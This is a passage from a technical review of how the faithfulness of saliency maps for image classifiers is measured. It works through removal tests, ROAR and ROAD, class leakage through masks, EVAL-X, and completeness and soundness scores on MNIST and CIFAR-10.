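A different measure, often called "faithfulness", changes one pixel at a time and restores it before changing the next. The score for an image is the Pearson correlation between each pixel's claimed importance $R_i$ and the drop $\Delta_i$ caused by removing it. The correlation is 1 if the two are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated.

This score can depend heavily on the fill. Take the three-pixel classifier $f = 2a - c$, with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$. With a black fill, the drops in output are $(2, 0, 0)$, and gradient times input scores 1 while the gradient map scores 0.94. With a white fill, the drops are $(0, 0, 1)$, and the scores fall to −0.5 and −0.76, although the classifier and both maps are unchanged.

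Changing single pixels also misses interactions between them. A variant that can reveal these interactions removes subsets of pixels and compares the drop with the total importance of the removed pixels. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) fixes the subset size at half the image, which is 392 pixels for MNIST and 512 for CIFAR-10, and notes that the exact score would take too long to compute. An MNIST image has about $10^{234}$ subsets of that size, so any practical score depends on a tiny sample of them. Removing half the pixels also produces images very unlike those the classifier was trained on.

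### Opposite rankings on CIFAR-10

Tomsett and colleagues tested AOPC and the correlation score on a convolutional network with 86% accuracy, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared four attribution methods:

- the gradient map without its signs
- gradient times input
- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score back through the network and returns only positive values
- SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average contribution over many subsets of pixels.

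They also included a Sobel edge detector as a baseline. For AOPC, they removed up to 100 pixels per image, about a tenth of the total, and replaced them with either the dataset mean or random colours.

When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best with the mean fill, and SHAP did best with random colours. The gradient map and deep Taylor decomposition were indistinguishable with the mean fill, but the gradient map did better with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the ranking was reversed and was the same for both fills. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input did worst.

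The edge detector's map would be the same for any classifier, so its good score cannot reflect faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues explain that such maps give low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these areas with the mean removes little that helps identify the object. The mean fill also removes edges poorly, because replacing all the pixels along an edge changes its contrast but leaves it visible. Random colours destroy edges more effectively, and both edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition had better most-relevant-first scores with that fill.

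This result also weakens Binder and colleagues' defence of guided backpropagation, since a good removal score can come simply from marking edges.

Gradient times input and SHAP did badly in the least-relevant-first test for another reason. Both produce negative values, and the test removes the most negative pixels first, not those closest to zero. Removing evidence against a class should raise its probability, but the network's confidence was already above 0.99 on 59% of the test images. For those images, the probability could rise by less than 0.01 but fall by almost 1. Both methods did worse than random removal over the whole test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less. The poor scores therefore seem to come partly from how the test treats negative values.

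The average correlation scores were close to zero for every method, with the edge detector lowest. Low scores are unsurprising because changing one of 1,024 pixels usually has almost no effect on a very confident prediction. The scores could mean that the maps are unfaithful or that the measure is too weak to detect faithfulness.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) tested more fill values on ImageNet, including black, white and two kinds of random fill. They used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. For deletion, some pairs of fills had a tau below 0.2. A version that removes square patches was much more stable, with values above 0.85. They recommend repeating any removal test with several fills, which seems like the minimum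 given how much the choice of fill can change the rankings.

### Agreement between images

An average over 10,000 images can be precise without revealing which map to trust for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues therefore ranked the methods separately for each image and measured the agreement between these rankings with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, when 100 pixels were removed, most relevant first, and replaced with the mean.

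Even that value depends on including the edge detector, which consistently ranked low in this test. Without it, alpha falls to 0.37. In the same test with random colours, alpha is 0.22 with the edge detector and 0.13 without it. The correlation score never exceeds 0.18.

Tomsett and colleagues take alpha from psychological testing, where it shows whether different raters agree, and they treat each image as a rater. Agreement could be low even with a perfect measure, because one method could be more faithful for a frog and another for a ship. They did find that scores varied by class, with frogs having better most-relevant-first and correlation scores than other classes but worse least-relevant-first scores.

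For SHAP, the AOPC scores from the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high score is good in one order and bad in the other, so if these are the raw scores, SHAP tended to look good in one test on the same images where it looked bad in the other. This is probably because some predictions are fragile and weaken whichever pixels are removed. Comparing each score with the score for random removals from the same image would help correct for this.

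Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network on one dataset, so they present their results as an illustration that these measures *can* be unreliable. They tested for consistency, which is necessary for a measure to be valid but doesn't guarantee it. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) calls the unreliability they found sufficient reason to distrust comparative rankings of attribution methods.

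*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out in a study of breast scans that the choice of class can also matter. Tomsett and colleagues track the class with the highest probability, which is wrong for 14% of their images. This is appropriate for explaining the network's decision, but tracking the true class could give different scores for the same maps.

### Erasing and adding ink on MNIST

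The usual black fill makes part of a removal test meaningless on MNIST, because background pixels are already black and replacing them changes nothing. If ink covers a fifth of the image, a saliency map that copies the digit ranks the 627 background pixels below all the ink. Removing the least relevant pixels first then gives an AOPC of exactly zero, the ideal score, for any number of pixels up to 627, even though the map doesn't use the classifier. Black fill also can't test whether a map is right to mark the empty gaps in a 3.

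Removing ink can turn one digit into another. Erasing the left side of an 8 leaves a 3, so the probability of "8" falls both because evidence for an 8 has disappeared and because the picture now looks like a 3. *c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes a test from the work on DeepLIFT, an attribution method, that uses this effect. The test erases pixels chosen to turn one digit into another and measures how far the log-odds between the two classes change. The conversions tested were 8 to 3, 8 to 6, 9 to 1, and 4 to 1. This is more informative than only watching the original class decline, because the test specifies what the new picture should be. But all four conversions erase ink, so they don't cover changes that require adding it, such as turning a 3 into an 8.

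A grey fill partly gets around this. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaces removed pixels with the average pixel value. If the ink is white and covers a fifth of the picture, that average is 0.2. Replacement then changes an inked pixel by 0.8 and a background pixel by 0.2, so the test includes the background but changes it much less.

C-Shapley estimates a pixel's importance from its average contribution within small connected patches. It was tested on two networks, one trained only on MNIST's 3s and 8s, with 99.7% accuracy, and the other on CIFAR-10's deer and horses, with 96.1%. The pixels ranked most important were removed from 1,000 test images of each dataset to see how far the predicted class's log-odds fell. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between that class's probability and the probability of all other classes. On both datasets, removing the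 pixels chosen by C-Shapley lowered the log-odds more than removing those chosen by two other approximations of Shapley values or by the gradient map.

Log-odds suit confident classifiers better than probabilities do. Drops in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 and from 0.60 to 0.51 are both 0.09, but the log-odds fall by 2.40 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. The comparison with the gradient map is not entirely fair, because Chen and colleagues used the same grey fill to compute the Shapley approximations and to test them, whereas the gradient map doesn't use a fill.

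The most interesting result is a picture of two misclassified digits, a 3 classified as an 8 and an 8 classified as a 3. The most important pixels were those that could form the other digit. One would hope to see this, and gradient times input could not show it for black pixels stored as zero. But two digits are very little evidence. With 99.7% accuracy, the network would make only about three mistakes on 1,000 test images, so a larger study would have to include correctly classified digits or use a less accurate network.

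Vu and colleagues give a similar example with a handwritten 4. Of the methods they compared, only SHAP marked the black area between the two upper strokes. They argue that this area is essential because filling it with white would turn the 4 into a 0, although a 9 seems more likely. People judging the maps by eye could easily have dismissed SHAP's marks there as noise.

### Images unlike the training data

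Images with pixels removed are unlike anything in the training data, and how much this lowers the score probably depends on whether the removed pixels are scattered or connected. For a 3-by-3 filter in a network's first layer, replacing an 8-by-8 block away from the border changes the input at 100 positions, while replacing 64 scattered pixels can change it at up to 576 of the 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. Scattered marks may therefore get better deletion scores than a connected region, even if they don't show what the classifier uses. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which deals with extremely large images, also warns that deletion can reward the shape of the removed region instead of its content.

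This may help to explain the conflicting results in *EvalAttAI* by Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023). They applied deletion and insertion to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the channel means as the fill. These are their rankings for a ResNet18 with 84% accuracy, along with those from their own measure, which the report returns to below:

| Rank | Deletion | Insertion | EvalAttAI |
|---|---|---|---|
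| 1 | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
| 2 | SmoothGrad | Gradient | Gradient |
| 3 | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | Gradient × input |
| 4 | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
| 5 | Gradient | Gradient × input | Guided backpropagation |
| 6 | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |

The deletion and insertion rankings have a rank correlation of −0.83. Grad-CAM did worse than random in the deletion test but was the only method to beat random in the insertion test. Since insertion is closely related to removing the least relevant pixels first, this result closely resembles the reversal Tomsett and colleagues found.

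The step size also limits what these curves can show. Nielsen and colleagues removed 5% of the pixels at a time, which is about 51 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Two maps that mark the same 51 pixels as most important get the same first result even if they rank those pixels in opposite orders. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* uses logarithmic steps because relevant evidence in its images can cover less than 0.01% of the area, so the first linear step could remove all of it.

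Researchers have tried retraining the classifier on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it, but this means testing a different classifier. The following measures keep the original classifier and change how the images are altered.

**c-Eval** leaves the marked pixels alone and looks for the smallest change to the others that makes the classifier change its answer. For a set $E$ of marked pixels, the score is

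$$c(E) = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that the label changes and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for all } i \in E$$

A larger value of the measure is better, because it should be difficult to change the answer without touching the important pixels. Suppose the three-pixel classifier changes its answer when its score falls from 2 to 1.5. If only $a$ is held fixed, $c$ has to rise by 0.5, so the measure's value is 0.5. If only $c$ is held fixed, lowering $a$ by 0.25 is enough. If only $b$ is held fixed, both $a$ and $c$ can change, and the smallest change that works has a length of 0.22. The measure therefore ranks $a$ above $c$ and $c$ above $b$, and it gives the black pixel $c$ credit without requiring a fill value.

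Marking more pixels can raise a map's score, so Vu and colleagues compared explanations of similar size. They tested eight methods on 1,000 MNIST images with two classifiers, usually marking 10% of the pixels. SHAP scored exceptionally high on these images and on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The rankings largely agreed with those from the DeepLIFT test and with expectations based on earlier experiments with people. The agreement with a different quantitative test is useful evidence, but the match with human judgements is less convincing because people may have preferred the more plausible maps.

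Their comparison with a meaningless explanation is also weak. For a photograph of a dog, LIME's explanation scored 0.6297 and a plain square in the centre of the image scored 0.6154, a difference of only 2%. The square probably covered part of the dog, so it may not be a bad explanation, but one example can't establish that the measure separates good explanations from bad ones. The search may also miss the smallest change, which would make the score too high.

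**EvalAttAI** adds a small multiple of the map $a$ to the image at each step and records how quickly accuracy falls:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

Nielsen and colleagues treat a steeper fall as a sign of greater faithfulness. Adding the gradient of a class score would normally raise that score, so lowering it requires reversing the sign or using the gradient of the classification loss. The size of the map's values also matters, because multiplying a map by 10 makes every step ten times larger.

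On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad ranked in the top two for all three networks Nielsen and colleagues tested. They had expected the gradient to be the most faithful because it works directly on the trained network. But their measure strongly favours the gradient, which is by definition the direction in which a small change affects the score most. For the three-pixel classifier, a step of length 0.1 along the gradient changes the score by 0.22, while an equal step along gradient times input changes it by 0.20. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that gradients are generally more faithful than other maps.

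**The perturbation-based measure** that Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) propose in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* makes even smaller changes. It raises or lowers every pixel value by one of the 255 brightness steps, in whichever direction increases the classification loss:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}\right)$$

This weak adversarial perturbation is often enough to change the prediction. The measure then restores the original pixels, starting with those the saliency map ranks as most important. If the map is faithful, the class probability should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

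They tested their measure on 15 combinations of datasets and networks, with an edge detector and a map of random values as baselines. It ranked the random map last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 cases. Insertion from a blurred image put each baseline in the expected place in 12 cases, but deletion did so only three times for the edge detector and twice for the random map. Their measure's rankings were also more consistent across the 15 combinations, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.466, compared with 0.236 for deletion. Blurred insertion was only slightly less consistent, at 0.432.

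These results make the measure a promising replacement for deletion, but none of the datasets was MNIST or CIFAR-10. One brightness step may have too little effect on some MNIST classifiers, since ink and background usually contrast strongly. The measure also can't make black pixels any darker.

SmoothGrad and the plain gradient again did best, and the measure again gives them an advantage. For a linear classifier, restoring a pixel changes the score in proportion to the size of its gradient, so ranking pixels by absolute gradient is always the best strategy. The same is true of c-Eval when the pixel values have room to change. All three repairs mostly measure how the classifier responds to small changes to the image. This is a reasonable test, but it is local in Ancona and colleagues' sense, so a map showing each pixel's contribution relative to a baseline can score badly on it without being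 wrong.

The altered images may also be less like the training images than they look. An adversarial perturbation barely changes the brightness values, but its pattern is chosen to mislead the classifier and doesn't normally occur in training images.

A more recent approach keeps the large changes but is meant to make them realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that fills in missing parts of a picture. This should avoid grey specks, but the generator may put back what the test was meant to remove. For example, if it fills a gap in a handwritten stroke with more ink, the classifier's output will hardly change even if that stroke was essential.

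### What a good score rules out

Maps that contain no information about the classifier provide a simple check on any faithfulness measure. Stassin and colleagues used three: random values, a Sobel edge map, and a smooth bump in the centre of the image. They compared these with nine real methods on 2,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and expected the dummy maps to rank near the bottom for faithfulness.

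None of the six faithfulness measures they tested did this for every dataset and network. With a ResNet-50, deletion and its patch-based version both ranked the random map highly. Another measure, which checks whether the class probability rises as pixels of increasing importance are added, ranked the central bump best or worst depending on the dataset. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that a deliberately nonsensical map called Fake-CAM outperformed leading methods on existing measures.

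A good score by itself therefore rules out very little. If a map clearly beats random values on the same images, with the same fill and removal order, its ranking probably has some connection to what affects the classifier. Beating an edge detector makes it less likely that the map succeeds only by marking edges, and beating the central bump makes it less likely that it succeeds only because the objects are in the middle. A random map with equally large connected regions would be another useful control, because it would help separate the effect of which pixels are marked from the effect of how they are arranged.

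These controls still can't show that a map has identified everything the classifier uses. When either of two pixels is enough to produce the full output, a map that marks only one of them still gets a perfect insertion score. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are sufficient along one sequence of altered images. The network could reach the same output on those images through a different internal computation from the one it uses on the intact image. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, therefore treats removal scores as complementary evidence, not definitive measures of quality.

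Removal scores provide less independent evidence of faithfulness when researchers also train on them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation method on differentiable versions of deletion and insertion. This is a sensible way to find pixels that strongly affect the output under those tests, but good deletion and insertion scores then show mainly that the training worked. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from tests that weren't used in training.

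## Masks that give the class away

A classifier trained on altered images can learn to handle them, but it can also learn from the alterations. The holes in a masked image are part of the input, so if their shape differs by class, the classifier can predict the class from the holes alone and ignore the remaining pixels.

### One pixel per class

Suppose a mask generator can already recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It assigns each class a pixel in the top row, from the first for aeroplanes to the tenth for trucks. Given a picture of a frog, the seventh class, it keeps the seventh pixel and replaces the other 1,023 with a flat colour. A new classifier trained on these masked images learns that a visible pixel in the seventh position means "frog", and it then classifies an image correctly whenever the generator does.

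This mask scores almost perfectly. Its Gini index is 0.999, the maximum for 1,024 pixels, its boundary is as sharp as possible, and one pixel is enough for the classifier. But that pixel probably shows background. Changing its colour would not change the classifier's output, whereas moving it one place to the right would change the output from "frog" to "horse".

This code works only on a classifier trained on the masks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier would do little better than chance when shown one pixel, although adversarial masks can mislead it in other ways. The problem therefore arises when researchers retrain a classifier to test a saliency map, or train the classifier and the mask generator together.

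### Removing pixels and retraining

The best-known test of the first kind is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour.
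3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better map. Retraining is meant to separate the loss of information from the effect of unfamiliar images. Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of 76.68%. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop to 0.5% therefore came from the unfamiliar images.

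"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" also tests ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that puts those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it stayed level until the 12 uninformative features had been removed.

On ImageNet and two collections of bird and food photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation never beat a random ranking of pixels and usually did worse. This may be partly because ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first and those with strongly negative values last. Squaring the maps made all three methods slightly better than random, probably because it removed the signs.

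Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of ROAR. The retrained network is not the one the maps explain, and it may learn to use pixels the original ignored. Also, when the same evidence appears in several places in an image, accuracy may stay high until all of it is removed.

The test also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods on CIFAR-10 at five removal levels, with three training runs each. That required 120 networks, too many to repeat the test on ImageNet. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy didn't drop for integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP) until 70% of the pixels were removed.

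These maps may do badly because they mark the wrong pixels, or because the masks reveal the class, as in the one-pixel code. If ROAR removes the seventh pixel from every frog picture, the retrained network can recognise frogs by the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the map gets the worst possible result. A test that keeps only the top-ranked pixel gives the same map the best possible result, and neither result depends on what the original classifier uses.

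### How much the holes reveal

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. They analyse it with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

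The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. On the right, the first term is the information the altered image adds once the mask is known, and the second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known, which is zero if the holes are plainly visible.

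In the one-pixel example, the mask identifies one of ten equally common classes, so the second term is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. The other two terms are zero, so the mask contains all the information available to the retrained classifier.

Masks made from real attribution maps also leak much information about the class. Rong and colleagues computed eight kinds of map for a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 85% accuracy: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and three averaged versions of each. They then trained new networks on the masks alone, as black-and-white images with none of the original pixel values, and the best reached almost 80% accuracy. Another small network identified almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with the mean, so the masks were easy to recover from the altered images.

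A faithful map of a ship may well have the outline of a ship. If a retrained network can recognise that outline in the removed pixels, ROAR penalises the map for marking the right region. When Rong and colleagues removed the top 10% of pixels according to smoothed integrated gradients, retrained networks reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 75.0% when 50% were removed. The extra removals may have destroyed evidence in the pixels while making the outline easier to recognise.

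### Filling the holes less visibly

Rong and colleagues try to hide the mask with noisy linear imputation, which estimates each removed pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the four direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the four diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are missing too, their values are also unknowns, and a computer solves all the equations together. Adding a little random noise then makes the pattern harder for a network to detect.

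For example, suppose we remove two neighbouring pixels, one on each side of a vertical edge between a black area (0) and a white area (1). If $b$ and $w$ are the new values on the black and white sides, then $b = \frac16 + \frac16 w$ and $w = \frac23 + \frac16 b$, which gives $b \approx 0.29$ and $w \approx 0.71$. The edge is softer but still there, and the two pixels are much harder to spot than two grey ones.

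ROAD, short for "remove and debias", uses this fill without retraining. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. Agreement is a rank correlation between two rankings of the eight methods, and the times are for evaluating one method.

| | Mean fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Agreement between removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
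| Agreement with and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Agreement with and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Time with retraining | 3,903 s | 4,686 s |
| Time without retraining | 18 s | 33 s |

With the mean fill, the two removal orders produced unrelated rankings, much like the conflict Tomsett and colleagues found. Among the four versions of integrated gradients, smoothed integrated gradients was the worst when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the best when the least relevant were removed first. With the new fill, it was the best in both orders. Retraining made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD can skip it and take less than 1% of ROAR's time.

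This is a useful improvement, but on Food-101, a set of larger photographs, the new fill made the removal orders agree better only with retraining. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, agreement fell slightly. Two tests can also agree because they share a bias.

### A preference for blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias by blurring attribution maps before running ROAR and ROAD on CIFAR-10, street-view house numbers and bird photographs. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78. A filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby did almost as well.

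They argue that a better score after blurring isn't evidence of a more informative map, because blurring uses only the map and can't add information about the classifier. This is correct, but a blurred map could still be more faithful if averaging removes noise that had scrambled the ranking. The 81 comparisons also overlap, since they include the same maps at three removal levels, and some of the differences were small.

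A simpler experiment avoids the question of noise by comparing two random masks, neither of which contains any information about the classifier. On the bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28.2% when one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area was removed. The shape of the removed region therefore has a large effect on the score, even when the mask is not based on which pixels are important.

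Noisy linear imputation probably adds to this effect. It can restore an isolated pixel well from its neighbours, which are usually similar on CIFAR-10, but the middle of a large hole has few known pixels nearby. A scattered map may therefore score badly because the imputation restores most of what the test removed. Blurring a map tends to improve its score but softens its edges, which is awkward for anyone interested in sharp boundaries.

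### Explainers that learn a code

The one-pixel generator may seem contrived, but training can produce something very similar. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, study methods that train a selector, which chooses the pixels to keep, together with a classifier that sees only those pixels. Two well-known examples are L2X and INVASE. In a typical version, both networks try to maximise

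$$\log p(\text{correct class} \mid \text{kept pixels}) - \lambda \cdot (\text{number of kept pixels})$$

Suppose a mask keeps 50 pixels of a handwritten 3 without encoding the class in its choice of pixels, and the classifier gives "3" a probability of 0.95. The mask scores $-0.05 - 50\lambda$. If a mask instead encodes the class in its choice of a single pixel and the classifier is certain, it scores $-\lambda$, which is better for any positive $\lambda$. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the image determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution never keeps more than one pixel. MNIST meets the second condition, with ten classes and 784 pixels.

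The selector can also use a feature that it leaves out of the mask. Suppose some digits are white on black and others black on white, and the selector uses a corner pixel to determine which parts of the digit to keep. The classifier can infer the digit's color scheme from the shape of the mask, so training doesn't reward the selector for keeping the corner. On three artificial datasets with such a feature, the jointly trained methods kept it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

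Their remedy, EVAL-X, is a separate classifier trained on random subsets of the pixels, where each pixel is kept with a probability of one half. These masks are unrelated to the class, so the classifier can't learn to predict the class from which pixels are kept. In the toy case, random masks would keep the seventh pixel of the top row equally often in pictures of frogs and trucks, so the classifier could use only the pixel's colour to tell them apart.

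REAL-X, their own explainer, trains its classifier in the same way while the selector learns to choose pixels for it. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains the two networks together. These are the MNIST results, next to 97.8% for a classifier that sees whole digits:

| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
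| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X kept a single pixel per digit. Its own classifier was right 96% of the time, but EVAL-X, given the same pixel, did hardly better than guessing. BASE-X marked some 1s and 7s with only a few pixels or none, since an empty mask can also indicate a class. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because the two are so similar, and it suggests that most of the difference comes from training the classifier separately.

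For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within five percentage points of a full-image classifier's accuracy. This rule would be a fair way to compare concision if the classifier were fixed, but when the classifier is trained jointly with the masks, the rule selects the setting whose masks encode the class in the fewest pixels.

EVAL-X has a weakness when masks are very concise. It is trained on random subsets of pixels, which for an MNIST image nearly always contain between 350 and 434 pixels, so a mask of one pixel, or even 50, is unlike anything in its training. This hardly affects the conclusion about L2X, since one pixel carries little information about a digit, but it could make the scores of other small masks too low. Varying the share of kept pixels during training would help. Jethani and colleagues got similar results from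 EVAL-X and from separate models trained on each subset of features, but it would be impossible to train a model for each of the $2^{784}$ subsets of an MNIST image.

REAL-X also has an advantage in this comparison because its selector trains against the same kind of classifier that later evaluates it. It has some independent support from a test in which two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X came first nearly every time, with an average rank of 1.08. These rankings measure plausibility, meaning how medically sensible the masks looked.

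These experiments also test which pixels predict the true label, but a particular trained classifier may use different pixels. To explain that classifier, the evaluator would have to learn the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels.

### Completeness and soundness

A fixed classifier cannot learn a code, but a mask can still make it give the wrong class a high probability. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) show a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird for which their classifier gives "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. They optimised one mask to support each label, then started from a grey image and restored the pixels in the order given by each mask. The average probability was about 0.90 for "bird" with the bird mask and 0.71 for "frog" with the frog mask.

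If a saliency method can make a convincing case that an image shows a frog, its case that the same image shows a bird is weak evidence. Gupta and colleagues therefore borrow two requirements from logic: completeness, which means that a proof system can prove every true statement, and soundness, which means that it can't prove a false one. By analogy, a saliency method should find support for the class the classifier chose but not for the others.

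Let $f$ be the probability of a label on the intact image, and $g$ its average probability as pixels return in the order of the map made for that label. This average is the insertion score. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the definitions amount to

$$\text{completeness} = \min\!\left(\frac{g}{f},\,1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\!\left(\frac{\max(f,\,0.1)}{g},\,1\right)$$

For the bird, completeness on the correct label is about 0.90/0.99, or 0.91. Soundness on "frog" is 0.1/0.71, or 0.14. The 0.1 in the formula stops tiny probabilities from producing extreme scores. It also keeps soundness from falling below 0.1, so 0.14 is close to the worst possible score.

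Gupta and colleagues applied these scores to a simple masking method of their own. It optimises a mask for each image and label, and fills the dropped pixels with those of another training image. They tested it on 1,600 CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-164 had classified correctly. For each image, they made masks for the two most probable labels and used the lower score. These are the averages with a grey fill:

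| Weight of the total variation penalty | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The total variation penalty made it much harder to support the second label and somewhat harder to support the first. This is a reason to use the penalty that doesn't depend on how the masks look to a person.

A linear classifier shows why requiring masks to be compact can keep them from supporting the wrong class. Suppose that 614 of the 1,024 pixels each add 1 to the score, 410 each subtract 1, and a positive score means "bird". An unrestricted mask can keep only the 410 negative pixels and get a strongly negative score. But if the pixels are arranged in a row in random order and the mask must be an unbroken run of 400, the average score is about 80, with a standard deviation of about 15, so almost every run supports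 "bird". Gupta and colleagues prove a similar theorem, also for randomly shuffled inputs. In real pictures, evidence for the wrong class may be concentrated in one place, such as the water around a bird, and then a compact mask can find it too.

A second CIFAR-10 experiment, which counted only masks that kept between 20% and 60% of the pixels, gave less encouraging results. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 lowered completeness from 0.99 to 0.80 but raised soundness only from 0.10 to 0.19. Without the penalty, the method could apparently make the classifier almost certain of a wrong label, and even the strongest penalty did little to fix this.

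Neither score measures boundary sharpness, since both use only the order of the pixels.

### A random map with the best deletion score

Gupta and colleagues also ran older tests on CIFAR-10, including the crop metric that Dabkowski and Gal designed:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion, grey fill (higher is better) | Crop metric (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
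| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask, penalty 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask, no penalty | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

The random map had the best deletion score, so Gupta and colleagues call the test uninformative here. This is consistent with the earlier concern that scattered grey pixels do more damage than connected ones. The crop metric was almost identical for every map, as expected when objects fill most of the frame.

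Insertion separates the methods, but it ranks the mask without a penalty above the mask with a penalty of 0.01, which had more than twice the soundness. Anyone choosing by insertion alone would pick the version that can more easily support the wrong class. The learned masks also have an advantage on this test because training rewards them for keeping the class probability high when only part of the image is visible.

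A method can also score well on soundness by ignoring the label and always returning the mask for the predicted class, because that mask will seldom support another class. Gupta and colleagues found one mask generator that did this, and NICE would benefit in the same way because its generator never receives a class. To detect the problem, Gupta and colleagues measure completeness on the other labels that have a probability of at least 0.01. Many CIFAR-10 images may have no such label, because classifiers such as the one Tomsett and colleagues tested often give the predicted class a probability above 0.99.

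## Classifiers trained to give sparser and sharper maps

The penalties on Gupta and colleagues' masks change the explanation but not the classifier. Other researchers keep a standard explanation method, such as the gradient or integrated gradients, and train the classifier so that its maps are cleaner. These maps are usually more concise than those of an ordinary network, but they describe a different classifier, whose accuracy is often only slightly lower.

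### Adversarial training in a one-layer network

Chalasani and colleagues use adversarial training, a common way of making classifiers resist adversarial perturbations. Each training step replaces the image with the most damaging version an adversary can make by changing every pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. Training then minimises the average over all images of

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, y)$$

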